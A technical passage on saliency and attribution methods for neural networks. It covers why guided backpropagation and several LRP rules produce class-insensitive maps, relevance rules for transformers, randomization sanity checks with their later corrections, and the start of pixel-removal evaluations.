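After three layers of the first matrix, dividing each map by its largest value gives (1, 0.615) and (1, 0.625), which would look the same when drawn as heatmaps. The second matrix rotates every vector by 45 degrees and lengthens it. Its one negative entry lets contributions cancel, so the angle between the two classes' vectors stays the same.

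In a real network the matrices differ from layer to layer. Once the product of the matrices nearest the pixels is close to rank one, it turns any vector from the layers above into nearly the same pattern. The upper layers can still change the map's strength and sometimes flip its sign, but rescaling removes differences in strength. The pattern still depends on the weights of the lower layers and on the image, because the activations enter the matrices.

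Conservation doesn't prevent later layers from losing their influence. If we divide each column of [[2, 1], [1, 1]] by its sum, the columns become (2/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2), and every unit passes on exactly what it received. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes Excitation Backprop as a Markov chain, or random walk, from the output to the pixels, in which the columns are probabilities. After one layer, the chance of reaching the first pixel differs by 1/6 between the two starting points. The difference shrinks to 1/36 after two layers and 1/216 after three, and the chance approaches 60% from either start.

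The condition about right angles matters for convolutional networks because two units that share no inputs have columns at right angles, so their relevance can't mix. A 1 by 1 convolution keeps every position in the image separate, so the directions converge only within each position. Overlapping 3 by 3 filters connect neighbouring positions, but convergence across the whole image is slower than in fully connected layers. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, which a few such filters can connect.

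The theorem concerns an infinite product of matrices, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated a chain of random matrices with the same numbers of channels as VGG-16, treating the convolutions as 1 by 1. When all the entries were non-negative, the columns became parallel to within the computer's precision after seven multiplications. Setting half the entries to zero slowed the convergence only slightly.

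### Measurements on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues compared saliency maps for the correct class and a random class on 200 images, using guided backpropagation, LRP and other methods. The two maps had a structural similarity very close to 1 for methods with the convergence problem, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 were indistinguishable by eye.

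They also devised a more direct test, cosine similarity convergence. It replaces the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, propagates both back to the pixels using the method's own rule, and measures the cosine between them at each layer. Five random vectors for each of the 200 images gave 1,000 paths. Because the vectors are random, the test shows whether the lower layers could transmit any difference between classes, regardless of which classes the network has learned.

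On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the cosine reached at least 0.99 for nearly every modified backpropagation method tested. The exceptions were DeepLIFT, the basic LRP rule (which is really a gradient method) and, to some extent, the αβ rule with α = 5 and β = 4. With those settings, the αβ rule converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisier. It did converge with the common setting α = 2, β = 1, so keeping some negative relevance isn't enough to prevent convergence. Convergence doesn't require a deep network either, since the median cosine for the z⁺ rule exceeded 0.999999 in a network with only six layers.

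The theorem doesn't cover every method that converged. PatternAttribution, for example, multiplies each weight by an estimate of how the useful signal in the data varies, and the products can be negative. Sixt and colleagues showed from the learned matrices why one direction tends to dominate, but did not prove that it must.

Guided backpropagation also falls outside the theorem, because its backward pass isn't linear. Suppose signals of 3 and −2 arrive at an active unit. If they arrive together, the unit passes on their sum, 1. If we send them separately and add the results, we get 3, because the rule blocks the negative signal. A fixed matrix would give the same result both ways. The filters also keep their negative weights, so the argument about ever-narrower mixtures doesn't apply. Guided maps instead look alike because the surviving positive signals add up to an approximate copy of the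 image.

### Repairs for convolutional networks

DeepLIFT passes back finite changes relative to a reference input, such as a black or blurred image, instead of derivatives. It tracks increases and decreases separately, and a negative weight turns an increase into a decrease and vice versa.

In the earlier example, S = −h, with h = max(0, 3 − x). As x rises from a reference value of 0 to 1, h falls from 3 to 2 and S rises from −3 to −2. DeepLIFT tracks the increase in x as a decrease in h and then as an increase in S, so it gives x a contribution of 1. Guided backpropagation gave x a value of 0.

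Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange by using only positive weights for increases and only negative weights for decreases. In the example, x would then get 0. In their tests, the altered method converged about as quickly as the z⁺ rule, which is good evidence that the exchange keeps DeepLIFT from converging. Numerical errors made its results unusable for the first layers of ResNet-50. The full method still depends on the choice of reference, and passing this test doesn't show that its maps are otherwise right.

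Contrastive LRP keeps the z⁺ rule but computes two maps, one for the chosen class and one for all the other classes together. It then normalizes and subtracts them, much as Gu and Tresp did with guided maps, which makes the result depend on the class. But the difference between the two maps can be tiny. For the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 1]], the maps after three layers, each divided by its total, are (0.619, 0.381) and (0.615, 0.385), so they differ by less than 0.004 at each pixel. After ten layers the difference is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is too small for 32-bit floating-point numbers to represent next to a value of 0.6. A clean contrastive map may therefore greatly enlarge a very small part of the relevance.

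Contrastive Excitation Backprop subtracts earlier, at the last fully connected layer. It applies the rule once with the real weights and once with their signs reversed, then sends the difference down through the remaining layers. The result contains negative values and varies more between classes. But the layers below still use non-negative matrices, so Sixt and colleagues argue that the maps would become insensitive to the class again in a network with more fully connected layers.

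A third approach, the composite, uses different rules in different parts of the network. A common composite applies the basic rule to the fully connected layers at the top and the αβ rule to the convolutional layers. This helped on VGG-16, because relevance no longer converged in the fully connected layers and the maps changed when Sixt and colleagues randomized the weights. However, randomization mostly made whole areas of the map brighter or darker and left the fine lines in place. The result resembles Guided Grad-CAM, where a coarse class-specific map determines which parts of a fixed drawing are shown.

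The composite didn't solve the problem for ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Below it, average pooling sends the same vector to every position of the last convolutional layer, and the composite applies the αβ rule from that layer down.

### Why LRP's developers limit negative relevance

Sixt and colleagues concluded that negative relevance is crucial, but LRP's developers have reasons to distrust some of it. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues say that an explanation's scores should add up approximately to the output, reflect how the model uses a feature in this particular input, and be negative for features that contradict the prediction. Gradient times input has all three properties in a linear model, while the gradient alone lacks them even in that case.

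One could approximate a deep network's score by a Taylor expansion around a reference image whose score is zero. In a ReLU network without biases, the reference can be an almost black copy of the image, and the expansion then gives gradient times input. Samek and colleagues object that this reference is usually far from the real image, which leads to spurious negative relevance, and that the gradients of deep networks are noisy. Deep Taylor Decomposition instead makes a separate small expansion at each unit, and Samek and colleagues present LRP as a sequence of these expansions.

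With contributions of 6, 4 and −9, the basic rule turns one unit of relevance into 19 units of positive and negative relevance that mostly cancel, and a slight change in the input can multiply these numbers. Limiting the negative part makes each step more stable. But the rank-one theorem applies to many such steps in sequence, so a rule can be sensible at each unit and still lose information about the class over the whole network. The z⁺ rule also lacks one of the three properties that Samek and colleagues ask for, because it can't give any pixel a negative score when the class score is positive.

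The usual advice is to choose a rule for each part of the network. Julia-XAI's software documentation, *LRP Rule Overview*, describes the γ rule as common in lower layers, with γ = 0.25 by default, and sets the αβ rule to α = 2 and β = 1. With these settings, the γ rule keeps more than twice as much negative relevance as the αβ rule in the example with 6, 4 and −9. As γ grows, the γ rule approaches z⁺. Sixt and colleagues did not test the γ rule, so their measurements don't show whether it keeps enough negative relevance to preserve the influence of later layers.

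*Playing the Network Backward* points out that Deep Taylor Decomposition justified the z⁺ rule but left the general αβ rule without a mathematical model. The paper provides one for ReLU networks by treating the backward pass as a game between two players who route relevance along positive and negative weights. The map is then the class score times the difference between two non-negative totals, one for each player. This model describes what an αβ map calculates but doesn't guarantee that the calculation is sensitive to the class.

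### Relevance rules for transformers

LRP handles smooth activations such as GELU with little difficulty, although they leave the guided rule ambiguous. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that LRP passes relevance through an activation function unchanged because each output comes from a single input. Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, and one of them has passed through a softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1.

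Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for these steps. At a multiplication, each factor gets half the relevance. At a softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, the rule is

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ( Rᵢ′ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ′ )

where R′ is the relevance arriving from above. With two inputs of 1, the outputs are 0.5 each, and an arriving relevance of (1, 0) becomes (0.5, −0.5). The softmax can therefore create negative relevance from purely positive relevance, which makes sense because raising one attention weight lowers the others.

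In linear layers, AttnLRP normally uses the basic rule with ε, which keeps all the negative relevance. Achtibat and colleagues switch to the γ rule for vision transformers, whose maps otherwise look noisy. They saw no such noise in language models. In their test on ViT-B/16, switching to the γ rule mattered more than the new attention rules. It raised the pixel-removal score of an older method, which treats the attention weights as constants, from 2.53 to 6.06, while AttnLRP reached 6.19.

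In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extend LRP to transformers that progressively merge neighbouring patches, such as Swin. They derive the merging step from the z⁺ rule, but in practice they use the γ rule with γ = 0.25 there and in the other linear layers. They acknowledge that a larger γ makes the map cleaner and biases it towards positive contributions. On EfficientViT-B2, γ also affects whether the relevance stays bounded.

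The merging formula in *HiLRP* also lets some negative relevance through before any γ enters, because it keeps positive weights rather than positive contributions. The two rules agree after a ReLU, where activations can't be negative, but many activations in a transformer are negative. With activations of 2 and −1 and weights of 1, the contributions are 2 and −1. Keeping positive contributions gives shares of 1 and 0, while keeping positive weights gives shares of 2 and −1. The rank-one theorem doesn't apply to the positive-weight rule, because its matrix has a negative entry.

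HiLRP treats attention weights as constants, as the older method does, because the softmax rule absorbs much of the relevance. In an ablation, Nishankar and colleagues found that 29% of the relevance remained with the softmax rule and 82% with constant weights, although the softmax rule located objects better on ViT-B. They also applied AttnLRP to five networks with merging or similar steps, for which AttnLRP has no rules. In four, the total relevance fell to zero, yet the highest-scoring pixel still lay on the object in 80 to 93% of images. With HiLRP, the total relevance at the pixels was between 13% and 77% of the class score, so HiLRP also conserves relevance only approximately.

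Both methods therefore keep negative relevance, in amounts that depend on γ, but their main experiments don't measure how quickly different starting vectors converge. Results for a related rule are a reason for caution. *Playing the Network Backward* applied the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 to ViT-B/16. After every layer's weights were randomized, the maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of the methods tested. The paths along which the relevance travelled had changed almost completely, but a map only adds up the paths that end at each pixel, so very different calculations can produce similar totals. Convergence may not be the only cause of the similarity. On VGG-16, the basic rule with ε kept a correlation of 0.341, and since that rule is close to gradient times input, some of the similarity probably comes from the image itself.

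### Splitting a network into two positive streams

Non-negative matrices don't have to lose the class if two streams run side by side and the method subtracts one from the other at the end. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a trained ReLU network f as g − h, where g and h have only non-negative weights. The step that makes this possible is

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

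For a = 2 and b = 5, both sides are 0. The network's output doesn't change, but subtraction happens only at the end.

We can apply the same idea to the backward pass with the matrix [[1, −1], [1, 1]], whose powers kept the two classes at right angles. We put the positive weights in W⁺ = [[1, 0], [1, 1]] and the size of the negative weight in W⁻ = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], and carry a positive stream p and a negative stream q through each layer:

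p′ = W⁺p + W⁻q and q′ = W⁻p + W⁺q

| Layers | Class A: p and q | p − q | Class B: p and q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 3) and (3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (1, 1) and (3, 3) | (−2, −2) |
| 10 | (256, 272) and (256, 240) | (0, 32) | (240, 256) and (272, 256) | (−32, 0) |

After ten layers, the positive streams for the two classes have a cosine of 0.999998, but the differences p − q are still at right angles to each other. The information about the class is in a small difference between large numbers, and someone who looked at only one stream would miss it.

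In deep networks these numbers become so large that Zimmermann and Loho subtract part of them at every layer. A setting between 0 and 0.5 controls how much they subtract. At 0.5 the result is a multiple of the ordinary gradient, and at 0 it is the raw gradient of the split network, made only of non-negative terms. In tests of VGG-16 on 566 photographs, the highest-scoring pixel of the gradient map lay on the object 89.8% of the time at a setting of 0.5 and 95.6% at 0.35, but only 40.1% at 0, below the 45.8% for random maps. At 0 the maps also changed least when the photograph changed slightly. This could be because they had collapsed to one pattern, but Zimmermann and Loho did not compare maps for different classes, and rounding errors may have contributed. When they multiplied the gradients by the activations in the same layer, the rate at 0 rose to 85.5%, so a map can highlight the object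 because of the activations even when a map of the gradients alone does not.

Their version of LRP, SplitLRP, sends relevance from the positive output through both streams. It produces a map of evidence for the class, a map of evidence against it, and the difference between the two. SplitLRP therefore keeps negative relevance, but the difference doesn't equal the signed gradient, as it did in the table, because LRP divides by a new total at every unit. The SplitLRP results that Zimmermann and Loho highlight for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 use only the positive map, which is the kind that the rank-one theorem gives most reason to doubt.

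## Randomization experiments: does the map change when the model does?

If the mathematical analysis is right, guided maps and many relevance maps depend on a network's lower layers and hardly at all on its upper ones. Anyone with a trained network can check this by replacing some of its weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in 2018. Their results for guided backpropagation are probably the best-known evidence against the method, although a programming error exaggerated them.

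### How to run the tests

The parameter randomization test needs a trained network, some images and a saliency method. The cascading version has four steps:

1. Draw a map of each image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and draw the maps again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, redraw, and continue until no trained layer remains.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

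In the single-layer version, the tester randomizes one layer, redraws the maps, restores the trained weights and moves on to another layer. This shows which layers a map depends on. The cascade is worse at separating the effects of individual layers, because every layer above the current one is already random.

The first step of the cascade, which randomizes the output layer, resembles comparing the maps for two classes. The output layer only sets how much each unit below it counts for or against a class, so random weights there define a class the network never learned. A method that produces nearly the same map for every class should therefore fail the test at this step.

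Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on three kinds of network. The largest was Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, which they randomized in 17 blocks, including the biases and normalization variables. The others were a small network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected network with hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units. They trained both on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

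They scaled each map to run from −1 to 1 and measured similarity with Spearman rank correlation, both with signs and on absolute values. For ImageNet they added structural similarity (SSIM) and the correlation of histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). They also looked at the maps as heatmaps of absolute values and in two colours that distinguish positive from negative scores.

For the label randomization test, they shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained a second network of the same design until its training accuracy exceeded 95%. Shuffled labels have no relation to the images, so the network can only memorize them, and its accuracy on new images stays at chance. They then drew maps of the same test images with both networks. They argue that if a map of a CT scan looks the same after training on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates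 to the correct diagnosis.

### Results by method

The gradient map and the Grad-CAM map changed under both tests. Grad-CAM's highlighted areas also became more disconnected when the network was trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both methods pass.

They reported that maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change in the cascade, however many layers were random, and barely changed when they randomized single layers. They also tested an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided map of one X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights. Training on shuffled labels visibly changed the guided maps of digits, but the maps still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily take them for sensible explanations.

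Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. On a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The maps also still resembled the originals when measured by SSIM, HOG correlation and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, and on Inception v3 its curve coincided with that of the plain gradient. The maps still had large scores on the bird, but the signs of those scores, which mark pixels as evidence for or against the class, had become arbitrary.

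The choice of measure also affects whether Grad-CAM appears sensitive to the weights. Adebayo and colleagues judged that it was, but its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed high, close to the scores of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth. SSIM compares small windows, here 5 pixels wide, and two smooth windows can look much alike even when the maps are bright in different places.

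Kokhlikyan and colleagues, who showed how much the input multiplier adds to the look of integrated gradients, repeated the label test on MNIST. After the model was trained on shuffled labels, the digit was still visible in maps made with the multiplier, but maps made without it looked random. They also ran the cascade on eight methods with no input multiplier. The maps changed when the weights were randomized for DeepLIFT and for all the methods that used unmodified gradients.

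An anonymous reviewer of the version that Adebayo and colleagues submitted pointed out a weakness in the label test. Features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize the image. A network that has learned true labels and one that has learned shuffled labels could both detect the strokes of a digit in their first layers and differ only in how they combine those strokes. Similar maps of those first layers would then be correct. The reviewer still expected a good method to show some difference between the two networks.

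### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps for Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled that output most closely and also changed least in the randomization tests.

In a second comparison, the researchers multiplied a photograph by the output of an edge detector, which blacked out everything except the edges, and drew the maps again. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much as they had for the full photograph, which the researchers took to mean that the methods mostly use the edges of the image. But a classifier may itself respond mainly to edges, and a faithful map would then also change little when the rest of the picture is removed. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it changes the image, not the network.

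Reviewers of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues raised similar objections. One wrote that the resemblance is unsurprising because neural networks process edges, and asked for a correlation between the edges and the maps. Another objected that the one-layer network the paper uses to explain the effect is more or less an edge detector, so edges in its map need not be an error of the saliency method.

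The comparison better supports a warning about how people interpret the maps. An edge detector also highlights features that seem relevant to the class, because a bird's outlines include its beak, eye and wing. Someone who already believes that the network recognises birds by their beaks will find the beak in the edge map and may take it as confirmation. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias and conclude that looking at maps isn't enough to distinguish a method that depends on the model from one that only processes the image.

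### A programming error, and what remains of the result

Guided maps can't stay exactly the same in a fully random network, because the last step of the backward pass multiplies the remaining signals by the new filters of the first layer. The maps can still look similar, because many random filters together redraw the image. Nie and colleagues found in 2018 that a random first layer blurs the guided map of VGG-16.

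A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' submitted paper noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked the same, pixel for pixel, as the guided backpropagation maps next to them. In one example, Grad-CAM was zero in the top left corner, so Guided Grad-CAM, which is the product of the two maps, should have been zero there too, but it wasn't.

A year later, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, reported that they could not reproduce the result for guided backpropagation. They wanted to use guided maps to compare ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images that an attack has altered slightly to mislead them. This comparison required guided maps to depend on the weights, so they first drew maps with random, ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The three versions' maps looked very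 different. They could not find the cause of the disagreement because the public code repository of Adebayo and colleagues contained no implementation at the time.

In 2020, Sixt and colleagues confirmed that an error in the original implementation had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the randomization reached the early layers. Their footnote refers to the junco maps, but the pair of bone X-rays deserves the same caution because it also compares a trained network with a completely random one.

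The insensitivity to late layers remains after the correction. When Sixt and colleagues repeated the cascade on VGG-16 with existing software packages and 200 images, randomizing the last layer left the guided maps unchanged, as Nie and colleagues had found for the fully connected layers. Methods that the 2018 paper had not reported as failures also failed the test, including RectGrad, PatternAttribution and the z⁺ rule of LRP. As a group, the failing methods kept an SSIM close to 1 even when some of the convolutional layers were random. The methods fell into the same two groups on ResNet-50. For some of the relevance methods, randomizing the last layer reversed all the signs in a map, so Sixt and colleagues also scored each map with its signs flipped and kept the higher score.

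The dependence on early layers can be informative. Itazuri and colleagues found that the guided maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 showed fine texture, such as the pattern of an insect's wing or the hair of a dog, while those of an adversarially trained network didn't. Their further tests showed that the maps reflected a real difference between the two trained models. On photographs whose original texture had been replaced with another, the adversarially trained network was right 11.1% of the time and the ordinary one 6.9%, although the ordinary network did better on normal photographs, at 75.8% against 71.5%. Repeatedly applying a filter that removes weak edges and fine detail also hurt the ordinary network more.

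This doesn't contradict the failure in the upper layers. The two networks already differed in the first layer, where the adversarially trained one had smaller weights, and the question was whether they respond to texture at all, not which class the texture supports. Itazuri and colleagues accepted that guided maps separate classes poorly and considered this harmless for their purpose. They also recommended judging a guided map only by comparing it with one from another model, because a single clear map can look meaningful whatever the network has learned.

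### Text and object detectors

Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the cascade on BERT, a transformer language model, which they had fine-tuned to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They randomized its layers from the top down, with ten random draws per layer, and scored each word with integrated gradients. The median cosine similarity to the original scores was near zero from the first randomized layer onward, with or without the input multiplier.

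Their measurements on images also suggest caution when a map does change. They computed infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the effect of small changes to the input. For integrated gradients on Inception, it rose from 2.8 in the trained network to more than 12 million when about half of the network was random. They attribute the rise to a less smooth network, which makes the average gradient along the path harder to compute accurately. Larger outputs could also contribute. If the random network's map is inaccurate, part of the difference between the two maps comes from numerical error and is weak evidence of the method's sensitivity. In the text classifier, infidelity stayed low.

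Object detectors are harder to test because they produce a class and the four coordinates of a box for every object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors trained on everyday photographs. For 15 detections, they compared the maps from the trained detector with those from the fully randomized one and scored six aspects by eye. A method gained a point if, for example, the texture of the map changed, and lost one if the randomized detector's map still highlighted only the object of interest. It gained one extra point if any aspect was positive, making the highest possible score 7.

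| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |

The versions with SmoothGrad had the same scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that success depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. But the most favourable row, for EfficientDet-D0, effectively tests the ordinary gradient rather than guided backpropagation because, as they acknowledge, that detector has no ReLUs for the guided rule to change.

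On Faster R-CNN, the low score came largely from a checkerboard pattern in the random detector's maps. The pattern shifted position on the image but still raised the SSIM between the trained and random detectors' maps, so part of the maps' apparent stability came from an artifact of the architecture.

For the label test, they trained two SSD detectors on images of marine debris. One used the true annotations, and the other used random classes and randomly displaced boxes and was trained until it reached 80% precision on its training images. The two detectors' saliency maps differed greatly in intensity.

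### Full randomization of recent networks

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) is the most detailed recent repeat of the randomization test. It compares maps from pretrained and fully randomized versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 on 565 ImageNet photographs. It leaves out SSIM because Binder and colleagues found that such scores can stay misleadingly high in top-down randomization. Each cell in the table gives the rank correlation of absolute values, then the HOG correlation. A dash means the paper does not include that method for that network.

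| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 / 0.009 | 0.148 / 0.134 | −0.003 / 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 / 0.101 | 0.233 / 0.214 | 0.010 / 0.038 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 / 0.069 | 0.020 / 0.072 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.180 / 0.129 | −0.502 / 0.151 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 / 0.348 | 0.277 / 0.424 | 0.272 / 0.362 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.216 / 0.340 | 0.224 / 0.351 | – |
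| LRP, basic rule with ε | 0.341 / 0.457 | 0.250 / 0.393 | 0.165 / 0.300 |
| LRP, γ rule | 0.092 / 0.370 | 0.254 / 0.130 | 0.027 / 0.234 |
| LRP, αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1) | 0.299 / 0.535 | 0.217 / 0.344 | 0.454 / 0.469 |
| AttnLRP | – | – | 0.124 / 0.176 |
| LIME | 0.257 / 0.864 | constant map | 0.248 / 0.861 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 / 0.868 | constant map | 0.131 / 0.867 |

The table confirms the 2018 results for gradients and Grad-CAM with newer software and more images. It also supports the mixed result for integrated gradients, whose HOG correlation is higher than its rank correlation on all three networks. The table doesn't include guided backpropagation, so it can't show how much of a guided map remains after full randomization.

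LIME and KernelSHAP show most clearly how an image prior can affect this test. Both methods divide the photograph into superpixels, hide different combinations of them, and fit a simple model to the changes in the class score. On VGG-16, KernelSHAP's rank correlation is only 0.075, so the scores of the regions have changed almost completely. Its HOG correlation is still 0.868 because the regions' outlines come from the photograph and are the same for both networks. XRAI also takes its outlines from the photograph, so it would probably show a similar gap. Hiding superpixels did not change the class score of the fully random ResNet-50, so both methods produced blank maps.

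Even the true gradient does not necessarily have a value near zero. Its rank correlation on ResNet-50 is 0.148, and SmoothGrad raises it to 0.233. Some similarity could come from the normalization layers, which kept their trained state, or from the pooling and skip connections that random networks of the same design share. On ViT-B/16, the weights that produce the queries, keys and values for attention also stayed as trained. The "fully randomized" model was therefore not entirely random, and the 0.454 for the αβ rule may partly reflect what the transformer had learned.

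For context, Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The tasks and data differ, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. But the similarity suggests that the αβ maps of a trained and a random transformer can agree about as well as maps produced by two different methods for one trained model.

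The results also varied from image to image. In a partial randomization, *Playing the Network Backward* ranked the images by how much their gradient maps changed and again by how much their αβ maps changed. The two rankings had a correlation between −0.10 and 0.30, depending on the network and the measure. A test on 10 or 15 images could therefore flag a method partly because of the images the tester happened to choose.

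### Can the task decide the result?

In all these tests, the tester expects a random network's map to look different from the trained network's. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that on some images it shouldn't. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background, so a trained network ought to respond to the digit, and an untrained convolutional network will too. If both maps mark the digit, both may be right. The same problem may arise with ImageNet photographs, which often have a single object in the centre.

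They describe this as confounding, which is when a common cause distorts a comparison. In their diagram, the task T (a set of images with labels) influences both the model M, because the network trains on it, and the image X, because the tester draws test images from it. M and X then determine the map S. To isolate the effect of the model, they average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ over tasks t of ( S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ) · P(T = t | X = x)

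Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. The original test includes only the ordinary task.

In their first alternative task, the network has to report whether an MNIST digit is complete. Half of the images have the bottom half of the digit deleted. For a complete digit, the guided map of a network trained on this task differed clearly from that of a random network, although the same comparison had shown almost no difference for ordinary digit recognition.

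Suppose the difference at one pixel is 0 for digit recognition and 0.6 for the new task, and the tester picks either task with equal probability. A complete digit is twice as likely to come from digit recognition, where all digits are complete, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The weighted average difference is then 0.2, and the method passes.

In a second experiment, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name what had been added, if anything, both to 99% accuracy. Each network's guided map marked the object it had to recognise, and the random network's map looked different from both. Plain gradient maps did equally well in this experiment.

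The third experiment placed two small photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of five classes. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned to name the object from the first group, such as an espresso, and ignore the one from the second, such as a baboon, reached about 77% accuracy. In the published example, its guided and gradient maps both marked only the espresso. Maps from a random ResNet-18 and from the original pretrained network, neither of which had been trained to favor one group over the other, marked both photographs.

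This last comparison is the most informative because it includes two trained networks and has a known answer. It shows that guided maps can reflect what a network has learned to ignore. However, the evidence is a set of example maps that readers have to judge by eye, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the late layers. Fine-tuning may have changed layers far below the output so that the baboon no longer activated many units, and a guided map would then leave it out. Testing whether guided maps also depend on late layers would require randomizing only the last layer of the fine-tuned network. The experiments therefore weaken the claim that guided maps are independent of the model, but not the finding of Sixt and colleagues.

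The causal argument is less convincing than the experiments. In the diagram, the task can affect the map only through the model or the image. The original test compares two networks on the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the path that would cause confounding. The experiments do show that a result on one task may not hold for another, since "the trained model" is a different network for each task.

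Averaging over tasks also makes the test easier to pass, because Λ usually differs from zero if the map changes on even one task. An edge detector still fails because it gives zero on every task. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate the existing methods, and they suggest comparing methods on the kind of task they will be used for.

### What a failure or a pass allows a user to conclude

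Failing a randomization test counts against a method only for questions that depend on what the tester randomized. Adebayo and colleagues describe this in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or data that don't alter the map. If a user wants to know why a network chose "tiger cat" over "boxer", the answer involves the last layer, so a map that stays the same when that layer is randomized can't explain the choice. The same invariance matters little if the user wants to know whether the early layers respond to fine texture. Sixt and colleagues suggest Alzheimer's disease as a case where local, low-level features of a brain scan might be enough for an explanation.

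A map that changes little when the network's weights are randomized may also contain information about the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues accept this possibility, but would use such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture alone is enough. It would therefore not be suitable for finding mistakes in what a particular network has learned.

High similarity between the maps before and after randomization doesn't prove that a map is wrong. The random network may respond to the same object, as in MNIST, a problem that testers can reduce by using images with several objects. Binder and colleagues also argue that the lower layers, when left unrandomized, may already limit which pixels can matter. Randomizing layers one at a time as well as in a cascade can reduce this problem. Drawing several sets of random weights per layer, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues did, makes the result less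 dependent on one unusual set.

Passing a randomization test shows even less. A program that returned new random numbers every time would have a similarity near zero at every step and beat every method in the table, although its maps would contain no information about any network. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues argued more generally that the tests can identify bad explanations but not really good ones, and that optimizing for them would not advance the field much.

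There is also no agreed score that separates a pass from a failure. Padmanabhan and colleagues write in their text that every method passed the parameter test because the maps had changed, but in two captions they write that Faster R-CNN failed it. Reporting the signed and unsigned similarity for each layer would be more useful, because readers could then check the layers that matter for their question.

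## Pixel-removal experiments, and why they disagree with randomization

A randomization test changes the network while keeping the image fixed. A pixel-removal test removes pixels from the image in an order set by the saliency map and measures how the output of the same trained network changes. Guided backpropagation did badly in the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues, but it beats the plain gradient in some pixel-removal tests.

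### Deletion, insertion and region perturbation

The deletion test replaces pixels with a neutral value, such as black or the average colour, starting with the highest-scoring ones. If the map is faithful, the model's confidence should fall quickly, so a small area under the confidence curve is good. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area under the curve is good.

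Suppose five pixels contribute 0.1, 0.5, 0, 0.3 and 0 to a classifier's confidence. Map A ranks them correctly, in the order 2, 4, 1, 3, 5. Map B follows an edge at pixel 3 and ranks them 3, 2, 5, 4, 1.

| Pixels removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 |
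| Insertion, map A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Insertion, map B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

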